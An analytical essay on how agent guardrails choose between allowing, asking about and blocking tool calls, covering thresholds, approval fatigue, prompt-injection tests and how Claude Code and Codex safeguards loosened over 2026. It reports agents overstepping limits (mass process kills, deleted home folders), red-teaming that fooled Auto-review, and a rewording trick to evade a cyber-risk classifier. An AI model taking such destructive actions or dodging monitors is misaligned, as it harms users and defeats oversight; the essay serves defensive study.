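In the earlier hypothetical, 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous, so the average p is 0.1%. That is just under the careful user's lower limit, so asking about every call would be slightly worse than having no guardrail. An alarm from the guardrail in that example raises p to about 17%, so blocking is the best choice even if the user is careful. An alarm from a cruder check that catches 93% of dangerous calls with an 8.5% FPR raises p to only about 1.1%, and a careful user should then be asked about the call.

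The three-way choice is older than AI agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz derived the two thresholds between these options by comparing their expected values. He also pointed out that the damage from an unwanted action depends on the situation and is greater when the user is concentrating on something else.

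LookOut let users set the thresholds directly, but Horvitz noted that anyone who does so is implicitly assuming how bad each outcome is. For example, OpenAI's open-source guardrail library includes a check that compares each tool call with the user's goal, and its example configuration stops a call when the model's confidence that something is wrong reaches 0.7. If that confidence were a true probability, 0.7 would be the right threshold only if a false block were 2.3 times as bad as allowing a harmful call. It's unlikely that anyone intended this. More plausibly, the confidence isn't a probability.

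### The curve of recall against false positives

Recall is the share of dangerous calls that the guardrail catches, or 1 − FNR. Plotting recall against FPR at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, so choosing a threshold means choosing a point on this curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random dangerous call gets a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

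The AUC averages recall over every FPR from 0 to 100%. An action guardrail that screens dozens of calls per task needs an FPR of perhaps 1% or less, so almost all of the area comes from settings that no developer would use.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reports tests on 1,000 synthetic agent records, half of which contained an attack. In its October 2025 results, gpt-4.1-nano had a high AUC (0.943) but caught no attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. At the same rate, gpt-4.1-mini caught 98.6% of them.

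The published precision figures are enough to reconstruct more of gpt-4.1-nano's curve. The next table applies this curve to the hypothetical 10,000 calls, again counting a false block as 1 and a harm as 100.

| Setting | FPR | Cost of missed dangers | Cost of false blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Catch 80% | about 1.5% | 200 | about 150 | about 350 |
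| Catch 90% | about 17% | 100 | about 1,650 | about 1,750 |
| Catch 95% | about 42% | 50 | about 4,150 | about 4,200 |

Depending on its threshold, the same model with the same AUC can cut the total cost by almost two-thirds or make it four times as high as with no guardrail. At these costs, and with one dangerous call in 1,000, an extra percentage point of FPR is worthwhile only if it raises recall by at least about 10 points. Raising recall from 80% to 90% adds about 15 points of FPR, so it isn't worthwhile. By the same standard, auto mode's second stage is well worth the extra dangerous calls it lets through, unless a harm costs more than about 780 times as much as a false block.

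A newer version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, online by March 2026, has much worse results at an FPR of 1%:

| Model | AUC, October 2025 | Recall at 1% FPR, October 2025 | AUC, newer test | Recall at 1% FPR, newer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.9997 | 99.8% | 0.993 | 58.5% |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.9998 | 99.8% | 0.954 | 0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 99.8% | 0.979 | 0% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.993 | 98.6% | 0.987 | 0% |

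In the first test, gpt-4.1-mini had an AUC of 0.993 and a recall of 98.6%. In the second, gpt-5 had the same AUC but a recall of 58.5%. Anyone comparing only the AUCs would have thought the two results equally good.

The zeros in the newer test are less alarming than they look, because the test has too few harmless cases to measure performance at the false positive rates that matter. It has 1,486 attack records, most of them from AgentDojo, but only 97 harmless ones. One false alarm is therefore an FPR of 1.03%, so "recall at 1% FPR" means recall with no false alarms. The precision that OpenAI reports for gpt-4.1-mini implies that it caught at least 95% of attacks with about two false alarms. An FPR of 2% would still be a burden over a long task, but the guardrail would be far from useless.

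A model's recall can fall from 80% to zero as its FPR drops by half a percentage point if it gives many calls the same score. Suppose most attacks and a few harmless calls get a confidence of 1.0. No threshold can separate them, so the guardrail has to stop the whole group or none of it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found this pattern in a guard model that reasons in writing before judging a chatbot's text and images. Its scores were at zero or one 99.8% of the time, and at an FPR of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A developer may have no way to make a guard like this more permissive, even if it is accurate overall.

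### Attention as a budget

In the formula for asking, m is fixed, but approval fatigue can raise it with each prompt. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) accounts for this by treating the reviewer's attention as a limited resource that the guardrail uses up.

Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions by hand, many of them chosen to be difficult. He judged 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 dangerous enough to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100 for risk, and a Claude Haiku model scored the rest. The guardrail could allow an action or send it to a reviewer, but could not block it. The penalty was 1 for sending a safe action to a reviewer, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 50 for allowing one that should have been blocked.

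With a perfect reviewer, the lowest-cost policy was to send almost every action to the reviewer. Turan attributes this result to his choice of a 50-to-1 ratio. The mix of actions also matters, since two-thirds of them needed a reviewer's attention, and allowing everything would therefore have cost about 25 times as much as asking about everything. With everyday calls, where perhaps one in 1,000 is dangerous, asking about everything could easily cost more than allowing everything.

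Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%.

| Capacity (C) | Share of actions sent for review at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through there | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is sent |
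|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, sending every action for review let more danger through than sending about two-thirds of them, and it also took more of the reviewer's time. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. If a guardrail sends 88% of routine actions for review, an attacker who puts 50 harmless actions before a malicious one gets the malicious action approved 40% of the time. If the guardrail sends only 26%, the attack doesn't start to work until there are about 100 harmless actions.

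Turan's study had no human participants. He assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and says that his result follows from that assumption. The decline among Anthropic's testers is some evidence that reviewers do tire, but even when fresh, the testers caught a smaller share than the 20% that Turan's reviewer catches when exhausted.

We can use the testers' decline to estimate how much each prompt adds to later harm. A drop of 12 points over roughly 50 prompts is about 0.24 points per prompt. If 50 more prompts are still to come and 1% of them concern harmful calls, one extra prompt now adds about 50 × 0.01 × 0.0024 × 100 = 0.12 to the expected harm. That is more than the 0.1 that the worked example assigns to the interruption itself. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a calculation with a fixed m underestimates the expected harm from asking.

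The 125 labels are another weak point. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance), they agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but if they disagree this much about which actions are risky, p has no single correct value.

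### Keeping the risk estimate separate from the costs

If someone decides that a harm is ten times as bad as they had thought, the threshold should change but p should not, because the call is the same. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested whether language models keep p separate from the threshold. The models reviewed code patches, not agent actions, but the decision has the same structure, since accepting a bad patch corresponds to allowing a harmful call.

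The study used 720 patches, two for each of 360 software issues. One patch in each pair had passed its tests and the other had failed. Four reviewer models estimated the chance that each patch would fail and decided whether to accept it. In one prompt, both kinds of mistake carried a penalty of 1, which puts the threshold for rejecting a patch at a 50% chance of failure. In the other, the penalty for accepting a bad patch was 10, which lowers the threshold to 1/11, or 9.1%. The prompts were otherwise identical.

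On average, the estimates for the same patch differed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points between the two prompts. Much of this was ordinary variation between repeated calls. After the researchers subtracted it, 2.0 to 6.8 points remained, and the 2.0, for DeepSeek, could be chance. Oddly, three of the four models reported lower risk on average when the penalty for a mistake was higher, which made them more likely to accept bad patches. Mistral's model gave 9.1% as its estimate in 37 of the 80 cases where the prompt showed that threshold, and in none of the 80 matched cases where it didn't.

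The next table gives the average loss per issue when accepting a bad patch counts as a loss of 10. Rejecting both patches gives a loss of exactly 1, because it discards the good one.

| Reviewer | Model's own decisions | 9.1% threshold applied to estimates from the 10-to-1 prompt | 9.1% threshold applied to estimates from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
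| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

All four models did worse than a program that rejects everything. Applying the same rule to the equal-cost estimates removed nearly all of the excess loss, so most of it came from the models' estimates rather than from a failure to follow the rule. A developer who wants decisions to account for costs should therefore ask the model only about the risk and apply the threshold in ordinary code.

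Kudum and colleagues built a version in which the reviewer estimates the risk without seeing any costs, a second model gives its own estimate, and code combines the two and compares the result with the threshold. When the costs were equal, it accepted 58% to 68% of patches, with a loss of 0.69 to 0.85 per issue. When the cost ratio was 10 to 1, it accepted none.

The formula leads to rejecting everything when a mistake would do serious harm and the estimates are weak. GPT-5.5 gave the best estimates of the four reviewers, but their mean squared error was 0.222, only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time. Half of the patches were bad by design, so evidence this weak can seldom bring the estimated risk below 9.1%. An action guardrail usually starts from a much lower p, so weak evidence may lead it to allow nearly everything. In both cases, adjusting the threshold can't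 make up for a guard that barely distinguishes good from bad.

### Probabilities that are too coarse

A score is calibrated if, among calls scored at 5%, about 5% turn out to be harmful. A guard model can classify accurately without being well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guard models it tested but gave less reliable confidence values. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of predictions that were right, calculated over groups of predictions with similar confidence. The best guard in the paper's comparison had an average error of 8.75 percentage points.

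The fast guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* did better, with an average error of 4.3 points, and a simple rescaling of its scores cut that to 1.5. Even this is coarse for the decisions in the worked example, which all depend on whether p is above or below about 1%. From an average error of 1.5 points, a developer can't tell whether calls scored at 0.5% are harmful one time in 1,000 or one time in 50. Finding out would require thousands of labelled calls in that narrow range of scores.

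Calibrated scores are still useful for deciding what to ask about. When the same guard abstained on the half of cases it was least sure of, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. But no user could carefully review half of an agent's calls, and the test covered harmful content, not agent actions.

### Harm that nobody can price

An error in H matters as much as an error in p. For large H the blocking threshold is roughly B/H, so a tenfold error in H moves the threshold about tenfold. The harm may also depend on facts that neither the agent nor the guardrail has access to. The scalex.dev article discusses access to `.zshrc`, a shell settings file. Many developers keep API keys in this file, so letting the agent read it discloses their credentials. The risk is smaller for other developers.

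Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by reducing H instead of estimating it. If a command runs on a provisional copy of the files, as in YoloFS, the worst result may be a few minutes spent undoing it. If H and B are both 1, the threshold for blocking is 50%, and a rough estimate of p is good enough. This doesn't work for leaked secrets or sent payments, so a fixed rule may be safer for those than a calculation.

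### Costs that fall on different people

The formula adds all the costs together as if they fell on one person. The user has to deal with the prompts and false blocks, but much of the harm can fall on others. Anthropic describes an incident in which its own agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The person approving the commands would not necessarily have been the one who lost that work.

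Suppose H is 100 for the company but only 10 for the user, who bears a tenth of the harm. The blocking threshold is then 0.99% for the company and 9.1% for the user. When the risk is between those values, the company should want to block a call that the user has good reason to allow, even if they agree about the risk. A company can impose its choice with rules that users can't override, which Claude Code supports. A confirmation prompt leaves the decision to the user, who has less to lose from the harm and more to gain from getting on with the work.

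## How deployment pressure makes guardrails more permissive

A false block or needless prompt interrupts someone, who can complain or turn the guardrail off. A dangerous action that gets through may do damage that nobody traces back to the guardrail. Once a guardrail is in use, people therefore have more reason to loosen it than to tighten it. Users can change their own settings, and vendors can retune the guardrail after complaints or change the defaults for new users.

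A guardrail that stops fewer actions isn't necessarily less safe. The developer may have raised the threshold for blocking, which also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Or the guardrail may have become more accurate, perhaps because it receives better information, and now blocks fewer harmless actions without missing more dangerous ones. To tell which has happened, we need the rates of false blocks and missed dangers from before and after the change, and vendors seldom publish all four.

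### Users who loosen their own controls

Claude Code users can write allow-rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands. It adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts with an interpreter such as `python` or `node`. Because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives, the interpreter rules also permit almost anything.

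It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one. Even if they are shares of only the rule writers, about 24% of active command-line users had a very broad rule, which removed most of the protection that shell prompts offered.

The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Rules stay in the settings file until someone removes them, so some of that growth would happen even if users weren't becoming less patient.

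Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure combines a drastic step, bypass mode, with one that can be sensible when an agent keeps running the same test command. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, but a few heavy users could account for many of those sessions, and some may have run in isolated environments, where bypassing prompts does less harm.

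Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of internal users let Codex run every command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent with its checks turned off. OpenAI staff presumably know the risks better than most people, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason.

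The figures don't record why people loosened their settings, but accounts from both companies suggest that prompts frustrated them. Trębacz and colleagues say that the restrictions frustrate users and often make long background sessions impossible. Anthropic reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated approving prompts, but that Nuro considered it too dangerous to skip them. One engineer, Kai Zhou, built a tool that had a small model approve the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He dropped it when auto mode came out. The two companies giving these accounts were promoting an automatic reviewer as the solution, so they had an interest in describing the problem this way, though the settings data make it believable.

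Agents can do real damage when guardrails are loosened. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that this happened most often in Full Access mode, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review turned on. Sottiaux explained that the agent tried to point the `$HOME` variable to a temporary folder, then deleted the user's real home folder by mistake.

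These reports are too few to establish a rate, and Full Access may be common among Codex users. Still, the default sandbox lets Codex edit only permitted folders, so it would probably have stopped most of these deletions. In the controlled test by Zhu and colleagues, attack success rose from 29.2% to 95.6% without review, which also suggests that turning off review is dangerous.

Codex used to run some model reviews even in Full Access mode. Vaughan (2026), who blogs about Codex, reports that version 0.153.0 removed them in September as unnecessary overhead.

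Nearly all of this evidence concerns approval prompts, and it shows that many users will disable a guardrail that keeps asking them to approve harmless commands. It is much weaker evidence of how they would react to a classifier that wrongly blocks one call in 250, as auto mode did in Anthropic's March sample.

Employers can limit what their staff can loosen. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) advises organizations to put their requirements in managed settings, which users cannot unset, because an instruction in a project file is only a preference.

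### The Codex rollback of July 2026

OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of the Codex command-line tool on 9 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026). Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* reports that the release included a new prompt for the Auto-review reviewer, known in Codex as Guardian. Four days later, version 0.144.2 restored the previous policy, request format and tool behavior "after rolling back a prompting regression", according to OpenAI's release note, which Vaughan quotes.

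The note shows that the new prompt made the reviewer worse in some way, but not that it was over-blocking. Vaughan writes that the reviewer treated ordinary `git push` commands to private repositories as data leaks, and also stopped routine package publishing and credential changes. That would be severe over-blocking, but the evidence is weak. For the blocked pushes, Vaughan cites the release notes for 0.144.0, which could hardly have described errors that users had yet to encounter. The post gives no source for the other two claims. The GitHub complaints it lists are about OpenAI's cyber-risk classifier, a different guardrail.

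"Regression" could also mean that the reviewer approved too much or often failed to give a usable answer. The restored request format is consistent with a technical fault.

OpenAI reversed a stricter policy within four days, possibly because of false blocks. But restoring the old policy made Auto-review only as permissive as it had been before 9 July. The prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned used version 0.144.5, so the 5.83% attack success rate probably applies to the restored policy. Running the same attacks on version 0.144.0 would show whether restoring the old policy reduced protection against them.

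Vaughan concludes that rewriting a reviewer's prompt shifts its decisions unpredictably, and is right that no set of tests can guarantee an improvement. But a vendor can run a new prompt on thousands of stored calls before releasing it, and would immediately notice if it blocked something as common as `git push`.

### Complaints about OpenAI's cyber-risk classifier

The cyber-risk classifier screens conversations for signs of hacking, whereas an action guardrail evaluates individual tool calls. When the classifier detects a high risk, OpenAI either sends the conversation to a less capable model or hides the response and warns the user that their account has been flagged. The classifier's false positives can't be added to Auto-review's false blocks, but the complaints about them show how a vendor can respond to pressure from legitimate users.

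Vaughan's posts cite 12 complaints on GitHub from people who describe their work as harmless. That work includes routine server administration, maintenance of a local repository and defensive security. One user reported that the classifier also interfered with the verification process that was supposed to help. Twelve complaints from an unknown number of users can't give a false-positive rate, and for most of them we have only the user's word that the work was legitimate.

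Vaughan infers from the complaints that the classifier reacts to words such as "token" and "payload", and that it becomes more likely to flag requests as a session goes on. One workaround Vaughan suggests is asking for a fix to a "credential-leak issue" instead of a "token exfiltration vulnerability". If this works, attackers can use it too. The classifier would then catch less as users learned which words to avoid, even if OpenAI never changed it.

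OpenAI's official remedy is its Trusted Access for Cyber program. Security professionals who prove their identity and role get a less sensitive classifier, and OpenAI stops switching them to a weaker model. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan) describes two later tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorized attacks such as penetration tests. Users need separate approval for each, and they must also protect their accounts with a hardware security key.

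Verifying users can make a guardrail more permissive without raising its threshold, because verification provides information about p, the probability of harm in the previous section's formula, that isn't in the text of the request. A request to reproduce a software vulnerability is less likely to be harmful when it comes from someone whose identity and job OpenAI has checked. OpenAI can therefore allow more of these requests while tolerating the same level of risk.

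Verification doesn't make an agent better at resisting instructions planted in a web page, though. For these users, OpenAI made the action checks stricter. Since version 0.146.1, released on 5 August, when a user chooses a model built for cyber work, Codex limits file changes to the workspace and requires approval for anything beyond it. Auto-review handles the approvals if available; otherwise the user does. The first version of this rule could fail on computers where an employer controlled the workspace settings, until OpenAI fixed it.

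### Why tuning on complaints is one-sided

A vendor that tunes a guardrail on user reports will mostly hear about false positives, because a user who got a harmful answer has no reason to file a report. According to Vaughan, an OpenAI engineer confirmed that such reports feed into the training of the cyber-risk classifier, which is a sensible use of them.

The same problem affects Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense*, a product that checks agents' tool calls. Its detector, still in beta, flags a call only if the call is dangerous and nothing in the trusted messages justifies it, so irrelevant but harmless calls get through. "Dangerous" covers leaking data, gaining extra access and destroying systems.

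Lakera says the detector's configuration "favors a low false-positive rate over catching every marginal case", the plainest statement of such a preference from any of these vendors. Lakera made this choice for the initial release, so it isn't evidence that Lakera retuned the detector after complaints, though Lakera may have expected them.

Lakera advises customers to start in a mode that logs detections without blocking anything. Customers then review the detections, adjust the thresholds, and report false positives before turning on blocking. This should reduce over-blocking, but a customer could complete every step without learning how much the detector misses, because missed dangers leave no detections to review.

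The remedy is to plant some dangerous calls and check whether the detector flags them. Lakera recommends a similar test for its fixed list of forbidden tools. Testing is more important for the detector because its output is less predictable than that of a fixed list.

Lakera also says that customers typically see a false-positive rate below 0.5% after calibration, but it gives no sample size and doesn't specify whether the rate is a share of calls. If it is, and errors are independent, a task with 40 screened calls could have up to about an 18% chance of at least one false flag. Lakera doesn't give the matching miss rate either, which matters because a detector that never flagged anything would also have a false-positive rate below 0.5%.

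OpenAI partly guards against one-sided tuning of Auto-review. In everyday use, it tracks rejections, delays, user overrides and the commands that the reviewer often flags. These mainly measure inconvenience, so OpenAI also looks for dangerous actions that the reviewer misses, using synthetic tests and red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to fool the reviewer.

### From optional preview to default

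Auto mode's first release was cautious. AI News Hub's *Claude Code Gets Auto Mode With AI-Based Permission Controls* (2026) dates it to 24 March 2026. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, called the mode a research preview, offered it only to Team plan customers and recommended using it in isolated environments. Developers had to turn it on themselves.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
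|---|---|
| 24 March | Optional preview on the Team plan |
| Early June | Available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services |
| 11 July | No special setting needed to enable it on those services |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Planned start of the rollout as the default in most Claude apps on those plans |
| 4 November | Default for the built-in tools of new agents that users set up with a Claude Code command |

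Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) describes the June expansion, and Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes the July change. By August, Anthropic had also replaced the advice about isolated environments with a narrower recommendation to review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. And it stopped charging Claude Code users on subscription plans other than Enterprise for the extra text that the classifier processes.

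Anthropic has a commercial reason to reduce interruptions, because a model that stops for approval every few minutes is worth less to customers. The company says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long-running work running for hours. The timeline is consistent with a commercial motive, but equally consistent with Anthropic becoming more confident as its test results improved.

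The effect of the new default also depends on what it replaced. It removed a check for anyone who used to read every prompt carefully. But Claude Code suspends very broad allow-rules in auto mode, so a user with a rule for `python` now has those commands checked. The November change may have tightened control too. Users who don't want auto mode for a new agent can say "run without asking", which is looser.

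Losing the prompts can be a problem for companies even if the classifier catches more. Hightower, who writes a newsletter on agent harnesses, points out that a company whose security policy relies on developers approving each action can't count on that approval under the new default. Team administrators can prevent this by setting a different default for everyone.

### Claims about productivity

Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code). These users chose to adopt auto mode, so it may not have caused the increase.

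Suppose busy developers submit 10 pull requests a month and everyone else submits 5. If half of auto mode users are busy developers, auto mode users average 7.5. If only a fifth of other users are, those users average 6. Auto mode users then submit 25% more, even though the mode has no effect on anyone. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that busy developers are more likely to use auto mode, since they have the most work for an agent and so gain the most from fewer prompts.

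Auto mode users might also have easier tasks or split their work into smaller pull requests. Anthropic could test the effect by turning auto mode on for randomly chosen teams and comparing all of those teams, including any that later turned it off, with the rest. It would also need to measure how much of the code passed review, because more poor pull requests would only create more work for reviewers.

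Anthropic also claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Auto mode probably caused this increase, because it removes most of the prompts. But the increase isn't evidence that the classifier judges well, since a classifier that approved everything would let Claude work even longer without interruption.

OpenAI similarly reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review. The two figures don't show how the products compare, because one measures working time and the other counts stops, and the products' old defaults were different.

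### The case that safety improved

Removing approval prompts that people don't read may make agents safer. The strongest evidence is Anthropic's study, in which testers rejected 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%.

The bypass figures strengthen this argument. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and people catch 13.6% of dangerous actions in the rest, they catch about 10% overall. Even if they caught 75.8% in those sessions, as reviewers did with the best interface Hossain and colleagues tested, the total would be only 57%. By comparison, auto mode caught 83% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's March sample.

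That comparison assumes that the sessions in bypass mode would switch to auto mode and that they face the same dangers as the others. Anthropic didn't change existing defaults when it introduced the new one, although it may have invited those users once to switch. If most of them kept bypass mode, the change mainly affected people who had at least been seeing some prompts. Auto mode's 83% isn't clearly better than the 75.8% that a careful reviewer catches, because the 83% comes from only 52 cases.

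Vendors have also tightened their guardrails, as with auto mode's hard denials, described earlier. A user who wants to send data to an untrusted destination has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so Anthropic has accepted some false blocks.

In its release notes, Anthropic (2026) lists further restrictions. On 30 October, it added an optional setting that stops Claude's file-editing tools from writing outside the working folders in every mode, including bypass mode. It also stopped users from approving a recently blocked call that they couldn't read in full. Since 6 November, in some configurations, Claude Code asks the user or denies the call when auto mode's server can't check it, instead of using a built-in classifier. That should let fewer dangerous calls through, but it will also stop harmless calls whenever the server is unavailable.

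OpenAI tightened Codex in a similar way in version 0.169.0, released on 13 November (notes reproduced in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). Non-interactive Codex runs now ignore a project's own settings and outside tools unless the user has explicitly trusted its folder, so a downloaded project has one less way to influence the agent.

The stricter defaults for cyber models and these autumn changes all came after the July file deletions. The release notes don't link any of the changes to the deletions, and the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic was responding to them.

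Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts and says confirmation fatigue is real. But he notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He had predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026 and says he would like to be wrong.

His doubts about the evidence are reasonable. All 720 attack attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed, but they were 10 tries at each of only 72 scenarios. If tries at the same scenario tend to have the same result, the evidence is closer to 0 successes in 72 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The testers had also optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who could practise against auto mode itself might do better.

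Willison gives an example that he thinks no version of auto mode could catch. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The downloader is malicious and steals every file it can reach, but the command looks as routine as `cargo build` did in the earlier example. Willison would rather limit the agent's access to data and tools, so that a mistake can do less harm.

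Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that red-teaming misled the company's own reviewer, Auto-review, into approving some commands. They don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

### Higher thresholds or better guardrails

The public evidence clearly shows that users removed checks and vendors reduced interruptions. It doesn't show that vendors have generally raised their classifiers' thresholds since release, and there is only limited evidence that the classifiers have become more accurate.

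Auto mode's second stage is the only design choice here with all four error rates public. It greatly reduced false blocks but let through a larger share of dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff when designing auto mode, so it isn't an example of a guardrail loosening over time.

The changes that followed Apollo Research's attacks look more like an improvement in accuracy. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the hardened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If only the threshold had become stricter, the classifier would still catch everything it caught before. The new misses suggest that the extra information changed how it classified the calls, although a model's outputs can also vary from one run to the next. Without a new false-positive rate, we can't rule out that it also blocks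 more harmless calls.

Anthropic's release notes also describe a check that Anthropic narrowed because it interrupted work. On 3 November, Claude Code began asking the user before any web or shell call sent their account email address over the network. Six days later, Anthropic limited the check to shell commands that contain both the address and a User-Agent, the label a program uses to identify itself to a website. It said other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop at the prompt. Claude Code now refuses the remaining cases instead of asking.

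If nearly all the leaks that worried Anthropic involved the User-Agent label, the narrower check is more accurate. If not, the address can now be sent out in other ways without a prompt from this check.

In the same release, Anthropic removed prompts for mods, which are add-ons that run inside Claude Code. Mods that Claude writes now turn on without a prompt in auto and bypass modes. Mods' tool calls also run without a prompt, even if a user's rule requires one, although rules that forbid an action still apply. Users who relied on "ask" rules lose that safeguard, no matter how accurate the classifier is.
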